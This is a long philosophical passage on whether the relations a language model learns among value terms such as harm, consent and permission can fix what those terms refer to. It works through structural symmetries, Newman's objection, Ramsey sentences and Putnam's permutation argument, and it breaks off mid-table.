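# Whether learned relations among concepts can fix what a model's value terms refer to

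## What it means for a model to know only how concepts are related

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the process, it learns how words are related, for instance that harm counts against an act, or that someone who refuses has not consented. People who build and use these models instruct them with the same words, so it matters what the words stand for when a model uses them. Philosophers call the thing, property or kind of act that a term stands for its *referent*, and the connection between the two *reference*. In principle, a model could learn every relation among harm, consent, permission and related concepts, yet have no other connection to harm, consent or permission themselves. The question is whether those relations alone would determine what its words refer to.

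Geometers met a version of this problem in the 19th century, when they began to treat "point", "line" and "between" as bare symbols in a list of axioms instead of words about space. Many thought that the axioms together defined the symbols. Moritz Pasch objected in 1882 that axioms supply only relations between the concepts and reveal nothing about the meaning of "point" or "line". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* agrees with Pasch and with the logician Gottlob Frege, who later attacked the same view.

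Language models have revived the relational view. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) holds that to use "justice" correctly, a model needs only to master the word's relationships to "fairness", "law", "equality", "crime" and thousands of other terms. This claim leaves open whether using a word correctly also fixes what it refers to. A few definitions from logic help to state that question.

### Structures, matchings and symmetries

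A *relational structure* is a set of items and the relations among them, ignoring what the items are. Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, write it as a pair S = ⟨U, R⟩, where U is a non-empty set of objects and R is an ordered list of relations on them. A relation here is just the set of pairs (or triples, and so on) of which it holds. For example, a structure might have three items and the relation {⟨a₁, a₂⟩, ⟨a₂, a₃⟩, ⟨a₁, a₃⟩}. Three people of different heights have this structure under "taller than", as do three books of different prices under "more expensive than" and three suitcases of different weights under "heavier than".

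An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one matching between two structures that preserves every relation, so a relation holds among items in the first structure exactly when its counterpart holds among their partners in the second. For example, three people ordered by height can be matched with three suitcases ordered by weight, with the tallest person paired with the heaviest suitcase, the middle person with the middle suitcase, and the shortest person with the lightest. Someone who knows one of these structures only *up to isomorphism* knows that it has three items in order, but not whether the items are people or suitcases, or whether they are ordered by height or weight.

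Such knowledge leaves the meaning of a relation open. Frigg and Votsis repeat W. V. Quine's example of "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney", which apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. They add that a list of those animals still rules out some meanings. It cannot be a list of creatures with a pharynx, because flatworms called planaria have a pharynx but no heart. But only someone who knows which animals are on the list can rule that out. In 1928, the mathematician Max Newman raised an objection about how little knowledge remains when the items are unknown as well.

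An *interpretation* assigns referents to all the terms of a language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the sentence "He is killing all of them", which is neither true nor false until somebody adds that "he" refers to Alfonso Arblaster and "them" to the pigeons in his loft. It also gives a legal example, in which one person has transferred a property to a second, who thereby holds it for the benefit of a third. This sentence describes the pattern lawyers call a trust. Every trust fits it, so nobody could work out from the pattern which people or property are involved.

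Some structures match themselves in more than one way. An *internal symmetry*, or automorphism, is a way to rearrange the items in a structure that preserves all its relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structuralism in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives the smallest case, which is two dots with no line between them. It also gives a famous one, the complex numbers, where swapping i and −i keeps every true equation of arithmetic true. A structure is *rigid* if its only symmetry is the one that leaves everything in place. The three people ranked by height form a rigid structure, since any rearrangement would put someone shorter above someone taller.

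If two structures are isomorphic, the number of ways to match the first with the second equals the number of symmetries of the first, including the one that moves nothing. This is because each matching consists of a different symmetry followed by the same fixed matching. A rigid structure has only the symmetry that moves nothing, so it can be matched with its copy in only one way.

### Six value terms

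A simple example network has six terms in three pairs of opposites: harm and benefit, consent and refusal, and forbidden and permitted. Harm and refusal count towards forbidden, while benefit and consent count towards permitted. The network is much too small to represent anyone's ethics, but a reader can check it by hand.

It has exactly four symmetries. Forbidden and permitted are the only terms that other terms count towards, so a symmetry must either keep both in place or swap them. If it keeps them in place, harm can stay where it is or move to refusal, which also counts towards forbidden. If it swaps them, harm must move to benefit or consent, the two terms that count towards permitted. Harm's place then determines the others: benefit takes the opposite place, and refusal and consent take the remaining two.

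| Symmetry | harm | benefit | consent | refusal | forbidden | permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | harm | benefit | consent | refusal | forbidden | permitted |
| Sideways swap | refusal | consent | benefit | harm | forbidden | permitted |
| Crosswise swap | consent | refusal | harm | benefit | permitted | forbidden |
| Swap of opposites | benefit | harm | refusal | consent | permitted | forbidden |

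The swap of opposites is the alarming one. A reader who knows the six words only through this network could take "harm" to mean benefit, "consent" to mean refusal and "forbidden" to mean permitted, and vice versa. Nothing in the network would correct the mistake. This reader would take "harm counts towards forbidden" to mean that benefit counts towards permitted, which is also part of the network.

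We can now add a one-way relation, "refusal overrides benefit". For example, a patient may decline an operation that would help. A symmetry of the enlarged network must map this fact to a fact in the network. The sideways swap turns it into "harm overrides consent", the crosswise swap into "benefit overrides refusal", and the swap of opposites into "consent overrides harm", none of which the network contains. The only remaining symmetry is the one that moves nothing, so the network is rigid.

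The new relation rules out the crosswise swap partly because it has a direction. If the added relation had been that refusal and benefit conflict, with neither taking priority, it would not have ruled out the swap, which only exchanges the two sides of the conflict.

Philosophers of mathematics have tried the same remedy for unwanted symmetries. Wigglesworth (2018) removes them by adding special predicates to the language that describes a structure, and others add the symbol "i" as a name for one of the two square roots of −1. But the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds it hard to see how "i" could refer to one root in particular, on any view of what numbers are. "Refusal overrides benefit" avoids this problem because it states a difference between the terms rather than just naming one of them.

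Graph theory gives some reason to expect a large network of concepts to be rigid. Among finite graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them, the share with any nontrivial symmetry shrinks to zero as the number of dots grows. But almost all large trees, the branching graphs that look like a family tree or a classification of animals, do have such symmetries, because they usually contain two end points on the same branch that can change places. Human concepts form neither random graphs nor plain trees, so the theorems only suggest that cross-links between branches matter a good deal for rigidity.

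Rigidity also doesn't settle what the terms refer to, because a network about a different subject can have the same structure. At an airport, fog and a strike count towards cancellation, while clear sky and a crew at work count towards departure. Fog and clear sky are opposites, as are a strike and a crew at work, and cancellation and departure. A strike also overrides clear sky. This network has the same structure as the enlarged value network, with fog in the place of harm and the strike in the place of refusal. Both networks are rigid, so there is exactly one way to match them, and it pairs "harm" with fog even though "harm" plainly doesn't refer to fog. The example works even with "counts towards", "opposite" and "overrides" keeping their usual meanings. Hilary Putnam goes further in his permutation argument and reassigns the relations along with the terms.

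### How training on text produces relations

A language model stores words as vectors, that is, as long lists of numbers that one can picture as arrows in a space of many dimensions. The simplest programs of this kind, such as word2vec, learn only from how often words appear near each other. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, describe what such a program learns. Let P_i be the frequency of word i, and P_ij the frequency with which words i and j share a short stretch of text. The statistic that matters is

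$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

If two words appear together exactly as often as expected by chance, M is zero. If "harm" and "forbidden" appeared together twice as often as expected by chance, M would be 1/1.5, or about 0.67. If two words never appear together, M is −2.

Training then compresses the table of all these values. It finds the table's main patterns of variation (its leading eigenvectors) and gives each word a coordinate for each pattern, scaled by the pattern's strength. If the vectors have enough dimensions and the table meets a technical condition, the dot product of any two word vectors equals the corresponding table entry. The vectors encode only the relations between words. Rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so a vector's direction has meaning only relative to the other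 vectors.

Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months of the year occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on the time between them. They proved that the vectors for the months must then lie on a closed loop, and their predictions matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models. Categories show a similar pattern. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) reports that words occur together more often the closer they are in WordNet, a database that links words to more general ones, and derives a matching hierarchy among the vectors.

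In the ideal case, the loop of months has 24 symmetries, because one can shift the months by any of 12 amounts and either keep or reverse their order. Nobody could tell from the spacing alone which point was January. Real text also relates the months to other words. Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, and the loop survived in vectors of moderate dimension. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year. These plausibly include words for weather and festivals, which would also help to break the symmetry because snow, for example, is more common in some months than in others.

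Counts of how often two terms appear together can't by themselves show which way a relation between them runs. If "refusal" occurs near "benefit", then "benefit" occurs near "refusal". This matters for the six terms because the relation that made the value network rigid was one-way. Large language models also learn from word order and longer context, and can pick up from whole sentences which consideration overrides which. Karkada and colleagues cite evidence that these models learn the simple pairwise statistics first and build on them.

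*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces the regularities in language to people's practice of referring to things, which has left traces in how words are related. For example, "snow" and "January" often appear together in text because it often snows in January in the northern hemisphere. This explains how text can carry information about the world, but a reader who has only the traces still has to find out what they are traces of.

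No current leading model is confined to relations among words. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, code, images, audio and video among the training data. It also lists reinforcement learning, in which the model's own attempts earn rewards, and records of which answers people preferred. Google DeepMind (2026) has since built Gemini Robotics ER 2, which takes in images, video and sound and reasons about physical space. Many models also act, by running code or operating software, and receive the results. A model that knows only relations is therefore an idealisation, used to separate what the relations contribute from what pictures, feedback and action add. These may add an *anchor*, a tie between a term and its referent that does not come from the term's relations to other terms.

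### Three accounts of what fixes reference

On the oldest of the main accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) attributes to Frege and Bertrand Russell, a name refers to whatever uniquely fits the description the speaker has in mind. Someone who thinks of David Cameron as the British prime minister who called the Brexit referendum refers to the one man who did so. This account needs at least some descriptive words whose referents are already settled, and rigidity doesn't remove that need. Each term in the enlarged value network has a description in purely relational words: refusal is the thing that overrides something, benefit is what it overrides, harm is the opposite of benefit, and so on. But strikes and clear skies fit these descriptions as well. Saul Kripke raised a different difficulty. Many people know of Richard Feynman only that he was a physicist,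 which is true of thousands of people, yet they still refer to him when they ask who Feynman was.

Kripke instead explains reference by causal history. Someone names a thing, usually while perceiving it, and other speakers pick up the name from one another in a chain that leads back to that first use. A borrower doesn't need to be able to identify the referent or the earlier speakers, because the word's origin matters more than what the borrower believes. The account is incomplete, since not every causal link preserves reference. Someone who learns the name "Napoleon" from history books and gives it to a pet has started a new chain. It is also harder to imagine someone naming permission by pointing at it than naming a baby or a mountain.

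The third account starts from *conceptual role*, the part a concept plays in inference and in relation to other concepts. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, illustrates it with Newtonian mechanics. Students never get a definition of "force" or "mass" in terms from outside the theory, and they learn these words by solving problems with them. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the idea to machines. They argue that reference is an optional aspect of a word's role, absent from words such as "justice" and "wit", and that a concept's relations can show what it applies to. For example, a postage stamp is whatever one pays for and attaches to a letter to have it delivered, so a stamp made of glass would qualify. The example is persuasive, but it relies on already knowing what "pay" and "letter" refer to, which a system that had to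 work out the referents of all its words at once would not know.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* distinguishes short-armed roles, which consist of moves from words to words, from long-armed ones, which also include perception and action. In a model that knows only how concepts are related, words have short-armed roles at most. In Putnam's Twin Earth story, a liquid on a distant planet looks and behaves just like water but has a different chemical make-up, and the inhabitants call it "water". Their word has the same short-armed role as ours but a different referent, so that role alone can't fix the referent. Some defenders of conceptual role semantics reply by counting perception and action as part of the role, and others add a separate factor for reference, perhaps a causal one. Both replies rely on something beyond the relations among words to fix the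 referent.

### Three separate questions

Disputes about what a model's words mean tend to conflate three questions. One is whether the relations a model has learned match the relations among human concepts in exactly one way. Mathematics and experiment can answer this question. The six terms could be matched in four ways, and adding one more relation left only one.

A unique matching is not enough by itself for reference. In the airport example, the value network fits the airport uniquely but is not about airports. Anyone who thinks that relations suffice therefore has to explain why matching the right domain counts as reference when matching the wrong one does not. Description theorists, causal theorists and conceptual-role theorists will explain this differently, and more data about the model may not settle which explanation is right.

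The remaining question is whether the model actually avoids harm, and treats refusal as refusal, across the cases it meets. Good conduct and reference can each occur without the other. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature, but few people would credit it with the concept of heat. A person who mistakes a coyote for a dog still means *dog* by "dog", which is why the remark is a mistake. Similarly, a model's word "harm" might refer to harm, because it inherits its meaning from the people who wrote the training text, even if the model misjudges which acts are harmful. Anyone worried about what a model will do therefore has reason to test its conduct directly, whichever theory of reference is correct. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and what the model's terms refer to could still affect what it does in other cases.

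## Newman's objection: what structure alone says about the world

Max Newman wrote his objection in reply to Bertrand Russell, who had argued in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) that we know only the structure of the physical world. Philosophers now call this view *structural realism*. It holds that there is a world beyond our experience and that we know how its parts relate to one another, but nothing else about it. A model that knows harm and consent only through the relations among words is in much the same position as Russell's human observer, who knows atoms only through their relations.

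### Structural realism

Russell held that we are directly aware only of our own percepts, such as a sound or a patch of colour as we experience it, and have to infer what causes them. He assumed that different percepts have different causes, and that the relations among percepts mirror the relations among their causes. For example, someone who hears three notes of rising pitch may infer that three events outside the ear also form a series, ordered by some characteristic that corresponds to pitch. The listener can know that the series exists, but not what the characteristic is. Newman compared this to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description. Elkind and Shipley dispute this account of Russell in *Why Russell Was Not an Epistemic Structural Realist*.

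John Worrall revived structural realism in 1989 to reconcile two arguments about science. One is that many successful theories turned out to be false, so today's theories probably will too. The other is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Worrall's main example was Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a vibration in the ether, a medium thought to fill all of space. There is no ether, but Fresnel's equations reappear unchanged in James Clerk Maxwell's later theory of electromagnetism. Worrall concluded that Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure.

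The example is unusually neat because, as critics cited by Frigg and Votsis pointed out, equations rarely survive a scientific revolution intact. Newton's equation of motion, for instance, survives in general relativity only as a limiting case. Worrall accepted this and replied that approximate survival was enough. Newman's objection raises a different problem, which would remain even if every equation survived intact.

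### Newman's theorem

Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, asked what someone knows if they know only the structure of the world. Such a person can claim only that there is some relation R under which the world has structure W. A short theorem shows that this claim has almost no content.

Let S = ⟨U, R₁, …, R_k⟩ be any structure, and let V be any collection with at least as many members as U. Then there are relations on V that give V, or part of V, the same structure as S.

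To prove this, pair each member a of U with a different member ρ(a) of V, which is possible because V has enough members. For each relation R_i in S, define a relation on V by

$$R_i' = \{\langle \rho(a_1), \dots, \rho(a_n)\rangle : \langle a_1, \dots, a_n\rangle \in R_i\}.$$

By this definition, R_i′ holds among members of V exactly when R_i holds among their partners in U. The pairing therefore preserves every relation, so it is an isomorphism between S and the part of V that it covers. If U and V have the same number of members, it covers all of V.

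The proof relies on the logician's definition of a relation as a set of pairs, triples and so on. Under this definition, any set of pairs of things in V is a relation on V. The claim that some relation gives the world structure W therefore implies only that the world has enough things in it. *Structural Representation Again* (2013) calls this conclusion incredible, because it would reduce physics to counting.

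### Counting the copies of the value network

Any six objects can take on the structure of the six value terms. Suppose a drawer contains a key, a stamp, a battery, a button, a coin and a candle. The table shows two ways to assign these objects to the terms.

| Place in the network | harm | benefit | consent | refusal | forbidden | permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One placement | key | stamp | battery | button | coin | candle |
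| Another placement | stamp | key | button | battery | candle | coin |

In the upper placement, "counts towards" becomes a list of four pairs: key and coin, button and coin, stamp and candle, battery and candle. "Opposite" becomes another list: key and stamp, battery and button, coin and candle. With these lists as its relations, the drawer has exactly the structure of the value network.

Any of the six objects can go in the first place, any of the remaining five in the next, and so on, giving 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 placements. Some placements produce the same lists. The two in the table do, because they differ only by the swap of opposites, which is a symmetry of the network. The original network has four symmetries, so its 720 placements fall into groups of four that produce the same lists, and the drawer can hold 720 / 4 = 180 distinct copies of the network.

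Adding "refusal overrides benefit" makes the network rigid, so no two placements give the same lists any more. In the upper placement, the button now overrides the stamp, while in the lower one the battery overrides the key. The 720 placements therefore give 720 distinct copies.

Rigidity therefore does not answer Newman's objection. A rigid network can be matched with any particular copy in only one way, but rigidity also quadruples the number of copies that the same six objects can form, and Newman needs only one. A network of a million terms would need only a million objects to form a copy.

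These copies are easier to construct than the airport network, in which fog really does count towards cancellation. A key counts towards a coin only because somebody put the pair on a list.

### Invented relations

Newman considered the reply that such a list is not a real relation. He called a relation *fictitious* if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he asked whether excluding fictitious relations would make the structural claim informative.

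He argued that it would not. Suppose we already know one structure that four events have. We can draw a map of that structure and name each event after its point on the map: a, α, β and γ. We now want a relation that connects a with each of the other three events and connects no other pair. "Denoted by letters of different alphabets" is such a relation. It is contrived, but it isn't fictitious in Newman's sense, because it is more than a bare list. The same method works for any number of events and any structure.

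A defender could insist on *important* relations instead, but someone who knows only which things each relation connects has no basis for ranking relations by importance. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic, unanalysable feature of the world.

Newman's own solution was to give up the claim that we know only structure. If we directly understand at least one relation among unperceived events, roughly that of happening near one another in space and time, then the claim that the events have structure W under that relation is informative. He warned that this concession is hard to limit, since someone may ask why we could not know other non-structural things directly too.

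According to Votsis (2003), in *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Russell conceded in a letter to Newman that he had been wrong to say we can know only the structure of the physical world. Scholars still argue about the letter, and Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, thinks a crucial "not" is missing from it.

Newman's solution would only partly help with the six terms. If "counts towards" has to keep its ordinary meaning, the drawer no longer qualifies, because keys don't count towards coins, but the airport still qualifies.

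### Ramsey sentences and Ketland's theorem

Later philosophers restated the debate with a device that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1929. Take a theory and divide its vocabulary into words that we already understand, usually words for observable things, and words that get their meaning from the theory. Join all the theory's axioms into one sentence T(P₁, …, P_m, Q₁, …, Q_n), where the P's are the theoretical words and the Q's are the observational ones. The *Ramsey sentence* replaces each theoretical word with a variable and adds that something fills the place of each variable:

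$$\exists X_1 \dots \exists X_m \; T(X_1, \dots, X_m, Q_1, \dots, Q_n).$$

A simple theory might hold that if something is a radium atom and decays, a suitably placed Geiger counter clicks. Its Ramsey sentence is that there are two properties such that, if something has both, the counter clicks. A theory and its Ramsey sentence have the same observable consequences. But the Ramsey sentence can be true for reasons unrelated to radium. This one is true if there are two properties that nothing has together, such as being round and being square.

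It matters a lot which words we replace. If we replace the six value terms and also "counts towards", "opposite" and "overrides", the contents of the drawer make the resulting sentence true. If we replace only the six value terms, the contents of the drawer don't make the sentence true, but the airport does.

Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, worked out exactly how much a Ramsey sentence claims. He divided the world's objects into observable ones, such as chairs and bar magnets, and unobservable ones, such as particles. He kept the words for relations among observable objects and replaced all the others, including those for relations between observable and unobservable objects. He then proved that a theory's Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model (in logic, a structure in which the theory is true) whose observable part is isomorphic to the observable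 part of the world and which has as many unobservable objects as the world has.

One direction of the proof is immediate. If the Ramsey sentence is true, some relations on the world's actual objects make the theory true, and those objects with those relations are the required model. The other direction reuses Newman's method. If a model meets the conditions, the isomorphism matches its observable objects with the world's. We can then match its unobservable objects with the world's in any one-to-one way and carry all the relations across. The theory is true of the world's objects under these relations, so its Ramsey sentence is true.

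This is a problem for structural realists who use Ramsey sentences to state their view. They wanted to claim more than that a theory fits the observable facts, without claiming that the whole theory is true. Ketland's theorem leaves them with only the claim that the theory fits the observable facts and is right about how many unobservable objects there are.

William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman had reached nearly the same conclusion in 1985. They held that the Ramsey sentence of a consistent theory is true whenever all the theory's observable consequences are true and there are the right number of objects. Ketland showed that this isn't quite right, using a theory of arithmetic with an extra predicate. For each number, the theory proves that the predicate doesn't apply to it, but the theory also proves that the predicate applies to some number. All its purely arithmetical theorems are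 true, yet it has no model that contains only the ordinary numbers. If arithmetic plays the part of the observable facts, the theory's Ramsey sentence is false even though every observable consequence is true. This correction narrows the objection slightly, but the objection still counts against structural realism.

### Which kind of structural knowledge a trained model has

So far, structural knowledge has meant knowing that some relations or other have a certain pattern. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, points out that one can also read Russell as claiming knowledge of one particular structure, up to isomorphism. Knowing that relations with a certain pattern exist amounts to knowing how many objects there are. Knowing a particular structure is far from trivial, because it includes how the objects are related and leaves out only which objects they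 are.

The six-term example shows how large the difference is. Six items form 15 pairs. "Opposite" holds in both directions or not at all, so there are 2¹⁵ ways to arrange it. "Counts towards" and "overrides" each have a direction, so each can be arranged in 2³⁰ ways, assuming nothing bears either relation to itself. Together, the three relations allow 2⁷⁵ arrangements, or about 4 × 10²². Arrangements that differ only in which item occupies which place share a pattern. At most 720 arrangements can share one, so there are at least 5 × 10¹⁹ patterns. Knowing the value network up to isomorphism rules out all but one of them.

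A trained language model fits this second description. Training gives it particular vectors with particular dot products, and different text would have produced different ones. Karkada and colleagues found that the vectors for the months form a loop. They might not have formed one, so Newman's theorem doesn't make such findings trivial.

But the structure a model learns from text is first of all a structure of words. One way to get from words to referents is to propose that "harm" refers to whatever occupies the corresponding place in some matching relations among things in the world. This proposal again requires only that such relations exist, so Newman's objection applies to it too. The objects in the drawer alone can meet this requirement in 720 ways, and in 120 of them "harm" refers to the key. To avoid this result, a defender has to specify which relations in the world the model's relations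 must match, or how the model is connected to them.

### Votsis on structures found by observation

Votsis grants that it is uninformative to claim only that some relation has a given structure. He argues that structural realists claim more, because they arrive at their structures by observation. He compares this to counting. Arithmetic alone shows that 133 + 123 = 256, but someone who counts two piles of 133 and 123 objects and gets the same total has learned something about those piles, and could have miscounted. Likewise, set theory guarantees that a large enough collection can have any structure, but we learn by observation which structure the observed relations actually have.

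This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, and it also applies to language models, whose training text bears traces of the things people wrote about. But the reason for connecting the model's network with harm instead of the contents of a drawer comes from the history of the text, not from the structure, so it is an anchor. Frigg and Votsis likewise say that a structure's causal and empirical grounding ties it to a particular physical system. They also raise a problem for the analogy with counting. A pile has only one number, but Frigg has argued that the same object can have several structures that are not isomorphic.

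Votsis also accepts that structure and observation together don't single out one relation, since different relations can hold of exactly the same things, just as "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals in Quine's example. He draws on Quine's later work to argue that no background theory removes such alternatives completely, and that realists have to tolerate them.

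A physicist may be able to tolerate unintended interpretations more easily than someone who relies on a model's value concepts. Suppose that in every case a model has learned from, people consented exactly when they signed a form. Consenting and signing would still differ in a new case where someone signs under threat.

### Keeping some words fixed

Another group of replies starts from the words that a Ramsey sentence leaves in place. Zahar (2004), in *Ramseyfication and structural realism*, argues that Newman's objection works only against a theory with no observational words. We can restate his small example with a value term. Suppose that, according to a theory, whatever breaks a bone is a harm, and every harm draws a complaint. Its Ramsey sentence is that some property belongs to everything that breaks a bone and only to things that draw a complaint.

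The Ramsey sentence here is that there is some property such that everything that breaks a bone has it and everything that has it draws a complaint. This is equivalent to the claim that everything that breaks a bone draws a complaint. If there is such a property, the claim follows, and if the claim is true, breaking a bone is itself such a property. A single broken bone without a complaint would refute the Ramsey sentence, so its truth depends on more than the number of objects.

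Zahar is right about this, but the constraints in the example still don't fix what "harm" refers to. Suppose that three of ten acts break a bone, and that those three and two others draw complaints. "Harm" must apply to the three and may apply to either, both or neither of the other two, which leaves four possible sets of acts. Zahar concedes that the constraints would be "hopelessly weak" if no word had a tie to experience apart from the theory, and this is the case for a model that has learned only relations among words.

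Structural realists also need the Ramsey sentence to carry information about what nobody can observe. Frigg and Votsis reply to Zahar that even some philosophers who believe nothing about the unobservable world can accept general claims about observable things, such as the one about bones and complaints. Ketland's theorem still applies to everything beyond such claims. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) classifies Zahar's line of defence, which it finds in a 2007 article by Worrall, as redefining empiricism more strictly than empiricists do.

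Worrall (2007) also offers a more radical reply, which is to give up the idea that each term of a theory has its own referent. On his view, a theory's structure as a whole may reflect reality without each part referring to a separate item. Zahar suggests much the same. Frigg and Votsis find it hard to see how a whole could reflect the world with no correspondence between parts at any level. Even if the proposal works, it can't supply a referent for "harm", because it gives up on finding one.

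Cruse (2005), in *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization*, denies that Ramsey sentences must collapse in this way. According to Frigg and Votsis, he argues that Ketland sorts relations by the wrong test. Ketland in effect splits "larger than" into three relations, one for observable objects, one for unobservable objects and one for mixed cases. Cruse thinks we should instead ask whether we can observe the relation itself in at least some circumstances. We can see that one thing is larger than another, so "larger than" can keep its meaning when we apply it to molecules. The Ramsey sentence then includes real information about molecules, and Ketland's proof no longer works.

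Peter Ainsworth proved a similar theorem for Cruse's version. The Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that gets the observable relations right everywhere and has the right number of objects that stand in no observable relation. With Cruse's change, we therefore learn how familiar relations apply to unfamiliar things, but we still learn none of the relations we can't observe. For value terms, it would help most if people could recognise relations such as "overrides" independently of the network, though the airport would still fit.

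### Restricting the relations to natural ones

The drawer's relations seem illegitimate because they don't correspond to any real division in the world. David Lewis held that some properties and relations are *natural*, meaning that they mark such divisions. If a Ramsey sentence required natural relations, having enough objects would no longer guarantee its truth.

Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi rejected this restriction and proposed adding expressions such as "it is physically necessary that" to the theory's language. No law connects keys with coins, so the drawer would fail the test. But Yudell (2010) argues that their proposal in effect depends on the restriction they rejected, and that structural realists may need natural properties.

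Many philosophers object that knowing which relations are natural means knowing more than structure. Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, reports a common complaint that the replies to Newman "give up the spirit" of structural realism. This complaint matters less to someone who wants to know what "harm" refers to and can accept something non-structural if it helps fix the reference.

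In *Ramsey equivalence*, Dewar (2017) grants the restriction for the sake of argument but claims that it still fails. If a Ramsey sentence captures a theory's structural content, then two theories should have equivalent Ramsey sentences exactly when they have the same structural content. Dewar tests different versions of the restriction against this standard.

Suppose that only natural properties count, not properties defined from them. One theory states that something is F, and another states that something is not G, where being G is just not being F. These theories differ only in wording, as when one person takes "harmful" as basic and another takes "harmless". Their Ramsey sentences are "there is a natural property that something has" and "there is a natural property that something lacks". In a world whose only natural property belongs to everything, the first is true and the second is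 false. This version therefore gives theories with the same content Ramsey sentences that are not equivalent.

The obvious repair is to also count properties that we can define from natural ones. But suppose a theory claims that every Q is an R, for example that every act of coercion is wrong. Its Ramsey sentence is that there are properties X and Y such that everything with X has Y. This is always true, because X and Y can be the same property. The Ramsey sentence of this substantial claim is therefore logically equivalent to that of the empty claim that everything is either P or not P.

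The repair has a further problem in rigid structures, which *Ramsey equivalence* develops from an argument by Melia and Saatsi. In the six-term network, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible selections of terms, including all and none. Before we add "refusal overrides benefit", the network's relations define only four of these: none of the terms, all of them, the two verdicts (forbidden and permitted), and the other four terms. The rest can't be defined because a definition that uses only those relations can't separate terms that a symmetry exchanges. Once we add "refusal overrides benefit", each term has its own description. By joining descriptions with "or", we can define all 64 selections, and in the same way any list of pairs.

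If a structure is rigid and the language allows definitions of any length, restricting ourselves to definable relations excludes nothing. The claim that some definable relations have a given pattern is therefore still only a claim about how many objects there are. Rigidity prevents harm and benefit from changing places, but it also makes this defence against Newman useless.

Dewar argues against treating the Ramsey sentence as a statement of everything structural in a theory. His argument leaves open whether natural properties help fix reference. "Harm" could still refer to harm, and not to a key in a drawer, partly because harm is a more natural thing to refer to.

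## Putnam's permutation argument and the replies to it

Newman's objection concerned people who know a pattern of relations but not which relations form it. Hilary Putnam, an American philosopher of mathematics and language, considered speakers who know far more. He argued that even if they had a complete language and knew whether each of its sentences was true, this would not determine what their words refer to.

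The simplest version of the argument permutes, or rearranges, the things a language is about. The proof needs only elementary logic, and it works however rich the language is. Button (2013), in *The Limits of Realism*, finds earlier arguments of this kind in Frege, Carnap and Newman.

### The proof

An interpretation W of a language has a *domain*, the collection of everything the language is about. W assigns an object in the domain to each name and an *extension* to each predicate. The extension is the set of objects to which the predicate applies or, for a relational predicate such as "worse than", a set of pairs of objects. The sentence "a is worse than b" is true under W if the pair of objects that W assigns to "a" and "b" belongs to the extension of "worse than".

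Now take a permutation π of the domain, which is a one-to-one matching of the domain with itself. We use π to construct a new interpretation, P. A name c that referred to the object c^W now refers to π(c^W). We reinterpret the predicates as in Newman's proof. If a predicate R had the extension R^W, its new extension R^P contains exactly the tuples ⟨π(a₁), …, π(aₙ)⟩ for which ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is in R^W.

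The words and sentences stay exactly as they were. It remains to show that each sentence also keeps its truth value.

A simple sentence "Rc₁…cₙ" is true under P if and only if the new referents of the names, π(c₁^W), …, π(cₙ^W), form a member of R^P. They do so whenever the old referents form a member of R^W, by the definition of R^P, and only then, because π never sends two different objects to the same one. So the sentence is true under P exactly when it is true under W. The same holds for statements of identity, since two names refer to one object under P exactly when they do under W.

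The next step covers sentences that combine others with "not", "and", "or" or "if". The truth value of such a sentence depends only on the truth values of its parts, so it stays the same if theirs do.

Sentences with "something" and "everything" also keep their truth values. Suppose "Something is F" is true under W because the object a is F. Then π(a) belongs to the new extension of F, so the sentence is true under P. Conversely, if the sentence is true under P, some object is in the new extension of F. That object is π(a) for some a in the old extension, so the sentence is true under W. The result for "Everything is F" follows, since it means that nothing fails to be F. When one of these words occurs inside the scope of another, as in "Everything is worse than something", we apply the same reasoning from the inside out. At each step, a formula is true of given objects under W exactly when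 it is true under P of their images under π.

Every sentence of the language comes from simple ones by finitely many of these steps, so every sentence has the same truth value under P as under W. Button illustrates the result with two cats, Ajax and Betty, and a third animal, Chad, that is not a cat. If we leave the labels "Ajax", "Betty", "Chad" and "cat" where they are and shuffle the animals underneath them, the same sentences come out true.

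### Harm in a rigid network

Suppose a small domain contains four acts, ordered from worst to best: a punch, a theft, a vaccination and a gift. "Harm" applies to the first two and "consensual" to the last two. Let π exchange the punch with the gift and leave the other two in place.

| Expression | What it refers to under W | What it refers to under P |
|---|---|---|
| "the punch" | the punch | the gift |
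| "the theft" | the theft | the theft |
| "the vaccination" | the vaccination | the vaccination |
| "the gift" | the gift | the punch |
| "harm" | the punch and the theft | the gift and the theft |
| "consensual" | the vaccination and the gift | the vaccination and the punch |
| "worse than" (worst first) | punch, theft, vaccination, gift | gift, theft, vaccination, punch |

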